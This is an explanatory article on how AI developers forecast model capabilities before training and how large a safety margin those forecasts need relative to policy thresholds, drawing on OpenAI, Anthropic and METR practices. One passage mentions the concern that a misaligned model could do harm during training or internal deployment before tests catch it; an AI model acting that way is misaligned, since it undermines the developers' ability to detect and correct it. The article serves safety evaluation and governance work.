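In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. The following month, it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for that level, as a precaution. In December 2025, it said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. This policy needs hardly any forecasting. If the company prepares safeguards for that level every time, a forecast that is too low can't leave it without them, although some models won't need them.

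Forecasts may affect training decisions even though there are no public cases of it. Companies keep their training plans secret, and a company that cancelled a run because of a worrying forecast would have no model to release and no report in which to explain the decision. Outsiders are much more likely to hear about a forecast when the company trained the model anyway.

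## How much safety margin a forecast needs

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a forecast and a capability threshold so that an ordinary forecasting error doesn't leave a dangerous model without safeguards. The required gap depends on the size and direction of the errors in similar past forecasts.

### From past errors to a chance of crossing

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a policy requires stronger safeguards at a task score of 50%, and a developer forecasts 40% for its next model. If forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance that the model reaches the threshold is

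chance = 1 − Φ((threshold − forecast − b) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of past errors, b is the average number of points by which past forecasts were too low, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

| Past errors | Chance of reaching 50% | Forecast needed for a chance under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 4 points, no bias | 0.6% | Below about 41% |
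| σ = 10 points, no bias | 16% | Below about 27% |
| σ = 10 points, 8 points too low on average | 42% | Below about 19% |

The margin for a 1% limit is b + 2.33σ, so a forecast of 40% can be reassuring or nearly useless, depending on the forecasting method's past errors.

The 1% limit is a choice. If preparing safeguards costs K, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of L, preparing them is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above K/L. A developer who thinks L is 100 times K should prepare safeguards at a 1% chance. One who thinks L is 10 times K should prepare them at a 10% chance, and could proceed without them on forecasts of up to about 45% with σ = 4, or 37% with σ = 10.

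Published tests mostly report the mean absolute error, which is about 0.8σ if the errors are normal and unbiased. The decision trees of Liu and colleagues missed by 4.3 points on average in random tests, so σ would be about 5.4 and the chance of crossing the threshold about 3%. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues predicted scores for large models with no test results, they missed by 15.9 points on average. In that case σ would be about 20 and the chance of crossing 31%, and the forecast would have to be below 4% to keep that chance within the 1% limit.

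Few developers have a long record of forecasts, and a σ estimated from only a few is uncertain. With five past errors and an estimated σ of 4, the correct calculation uses Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve. This raises the chance of crossing the threshold from 0.6% to 2.7%, and the forecast has to be below about 36% instead of 41%. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a reason to start keeping a record of their forecasts, because under it the European Commission expects a safety margin to reflect the accuracy of similar past assessments.

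### Which way each method errs

A safety team needs signed errors as well as the mean absolute error, because forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the mean absolute error doesn't distinguish them from forecasts that are too high.

| Situation | Average of comparables | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Planned model within the range of past models | Either way | Either way |
| Planned model larger than any past model | Too low | Either way |
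| A jump in ability between the past models and the planned one | Too low | Usually too low |
| Better training methods arrive after the forecast | Too low | Too low |

In the invented five-model catalogue, the forecast for each of the three largest models was the average score of the two models just below it, and these forecasts were 12 to 13.5 points too low. The standard deviation of the errors was less than one point. A developer who based the safety margin only on that standard deviation would add about two points and still forecast too low every time, because nearly all of the error is bias.

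Fitted trends have no such consistent bias. Marin's mixture-of-experts model did better than forecast, while GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest programming problems. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer has to widen the margin in proportion to σ instead of adding a constant correction.

For a record-size run, it seems sensible to treat the average of comparables as a minimum and the fitted trend as the central forecast. If the minimum is already above the threshold, there is little doubt that the model will cross it, but we can infer very little about whether the model is safe from a minimum below the threshold.

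### Jumps and the normal curve

A normal curve describes many small errors that partly cancel. A sudden gain in ability causes one large forecast error in one direction, and a record of forecasts made during smooth progress won't include errors of that kind.

Suppose σ is 4, but there is also a 5% chance that the new model makes a jump that adds 30 points to its score. The total chance of crossing the threshold is 0.95 × 0.6% + 5%, or about 5.6%, which is nine times the chance under the normal curve alone. The developer would probably not know about the risk of a jump, because even if each of ten past forecasts had the same 5% chance, there would be a 60% chance that none of them included one.

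A slightly bigger margin doesn't help much either. If the forecast were 30% instead of 40%, a jump would still take the model to about 60%, and the chance of crossing would still be about 5%. To get that chance under 1%, the forecast would have to be below about 17%, a margin of 33 points instead of 9. This calculation also assumes that the size and probability of the jump are known, which they never are.

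### When the score isn't the danger

So far the threshold has been a score of exactly 50%, but real thresholds are rarely scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases the harm an amateur could do by helping them build a biological weapon. Testers must first define "meaningfully" and choose which weapons count.

If the dangerous level is itself uncertain, centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, that uncertainty combines with the forecast's 4-point standard deviation to give √(4² + 10²) ≈ 10.8 points. The chance that a model forecast at 40% is dangerous then rises from 0.6% to about 18%. Even a perfect forecast would leave it at 16%. Past some point, better scaling laws don't improve safety any further, and the effort should go into finding out how scores relate to danger.

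The score can understate or overstate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. By contrast, METR has found that AI agents that solve many hour-long programming tasks make disastrous mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine.

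Anthropic has run into this problem with its own thresholds. Its explanation of the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of its quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

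One response is to build a margin into the threshold as well as the forecast. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting thresholds at roughly the level of "substantial" harm, leaving a margin below "severe". It also recommends testing with a larger sample whenever a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 45% on 100 questions has a 95% interval of about 35% to 55%, which overlaps it. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the interval is about 42% to 48%, which is entirely below the threshold.

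*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) adds that experts should agree on the threshold when they design a test, not debate it once they have results. This stops a company from changing the threshold to suit a finished model, but a fixed test goes out of date. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped its prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious.

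### What a promise can be tied to

A developer that makes a safety promise before training can tie the promise to a forecast or to something it knows, or will know, more reliably.

| Promise tied to | Main cost | Cost of a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast with a margin | Small training runs and a record of past errors | A harmless model waits for safeguards | Jumps, and abilities nobody forecast |
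| Planned compute and data | Very little | Harmless large models carry extra duties | Dangerous models trained efficiently |
| Tests during training | Weeks of testing, and possibly a pause | An expensive run stops while staff investigate | Abilities that appear between tests or after them |
| Safeguards for the next tier, whatever the forecast | Building and running them every time | Restrictions on harmless models | Models that skip a tier, and tiers with no known safeguards |

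#### A forecast with a margin

METR published an example in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, then projected how long the time horizon of OpenAI's models could get in the next six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of starting points and growth rates, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally good model 60 days earlier. Only 2.5% of the projections for April 2026 were above 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering.

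Readers can see this margin and check it later. METR also acknowledged that it had been making such projections for only about eight months, relied on assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't verified, and couldn't rule out a break in the trend.

The margin would have been uncomfortably thin for other companies. After METR corrected a measurement mistake in March 2026, its time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval reaching 66 hours. Checking the 20-hour limit would also have been difficult, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

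A wide margin also causes false alarms. Suppose a harmless model will score 30% and forecasts of its score are unbiased. With σ = 4 and the 1% rule, the developer prepares safeguards if the forecast is above about 41%, which happens about 0.4% of the time. With σ = 10, the cutoff falls to about 27%, and the forecast exceeds it 63% of the time. A developer with poor forecasts would therefore prepare safeguards for most models like this one, and forecasting would save it little work.

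From the start, Anthropic chose not to tie its promises to forecasts. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, the company would forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. These forecasts were "not hard commitments" and served only to inform executives and the board.

#### Planned compute and data

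A developer controls its inputs, so it can know before training whether it will keep a promise about them. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, includes such a promise. The company considers its model safe to develop if the model isn't specially trained on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences, and scores well below the leading models of early 2024 on inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities. The company can't check the scores until it has a model to test.

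Compute is easier to count than capabilities, but it is a worse guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that capability thresholds are a compromise between compute and risk thresholds, because they are more directly linked to risk than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk itself.

False alarms also become more common as compute gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying it, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold would exempt most of those models, but it could also miss more of the dangerous models that developers train efficiently.

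#### Tests during training

Anthropic's 2023 policy had the most explicit buffer of any company's. The company aimed for its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it ran them at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model just below the trigger level at one test would be at four times that level at the next. Its effective compute could then grow by only another factor of 1.5 before it became dangerous. If the second test came 60 days into a run at constant speed, the company would have 30 days to run the test and act on it. That isn't much time, given that METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation.

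How well the buffer works depends on how steeply the ability rises with compute. In the invented catalogue, the log-odds of the score rise by 0.704 for each tenfold increase in compute. If 50% is dangerous, the alarm level is about 37%. A model just below the alarm level would score about 47% at the next test, so the developer would catch it before it reached 50%.

If the ability rose ten times as steeply, the alarm level would be 0.4%, which a short test can't distinguish from zero. If the test can't reliably detect scores below 5%, the alarm comes at a factor of only 2.6 below the danger level. A model that scores just under 5% on one test could then pass the danger level before the next test and score 78% on it.

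Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to buffers because a buffer works only if a dangerous ability has easier precursors and evaluators detect them early enough. The gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, or the two may appear together, leaving no warning. They accept that thorough tests after training could still catch a model that people might misuse. They worry more about a misaligned model, which could do harm during training or while the company uses it internally.

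Tests partway through a training run also tend to understate what the finished model will do, because the model hasn't yet been through all its fine-tuning. Anthropic tried to compensate by fine-tuning the partly trained model before testing it, and by counting an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model with a 10% chance per try would pass such a task about 65% of the time.

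After a false alarm, this policy required Anthropic to pause training, work out whether the test had been too cautious, write a new test and update the policy before continuing. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The company replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates in 2024, saying that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how big a buffer should be. It also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because teams had been testing often instead of thoroughly. Both reasons are fair, but outsiders can check a stated buffer against later results, which they can't do with an informal estimate.

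A developer close to a threshold can also scale up training in smaller steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Development can then continue while each forecast covers a smaller increase.

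#### Safeguards ready in advance

A developer can also skip the forecast and prepare for the next tier every time. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this, because it required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model hadn't. The company expected false alarms, and said there might be a long period in which it couldn't rule out the risk even though models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold.

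Such false alarms need not delay a model if the safeguards already exist. According to the safety report *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI treated that model as High capability in biology, as it had other recent models, and reused the safeguards from GPT-5. Most of the work comes with the first model at a new tier. Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model, would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security. It later judged that it had implemented ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

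Preparing one tier ahead doesn't help if a model skips that tier. The 2025 policy therefore required a second assessment alongside the upgrade to confirm that the model didn't need the tier above.

A developer may be unable to prepare for the highest tiers, however much it spends. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A company that promised to have that level of security ready could keep its promise only by not training a model that needed it. Anthropic now says it can't commit to such safeguards on its own.
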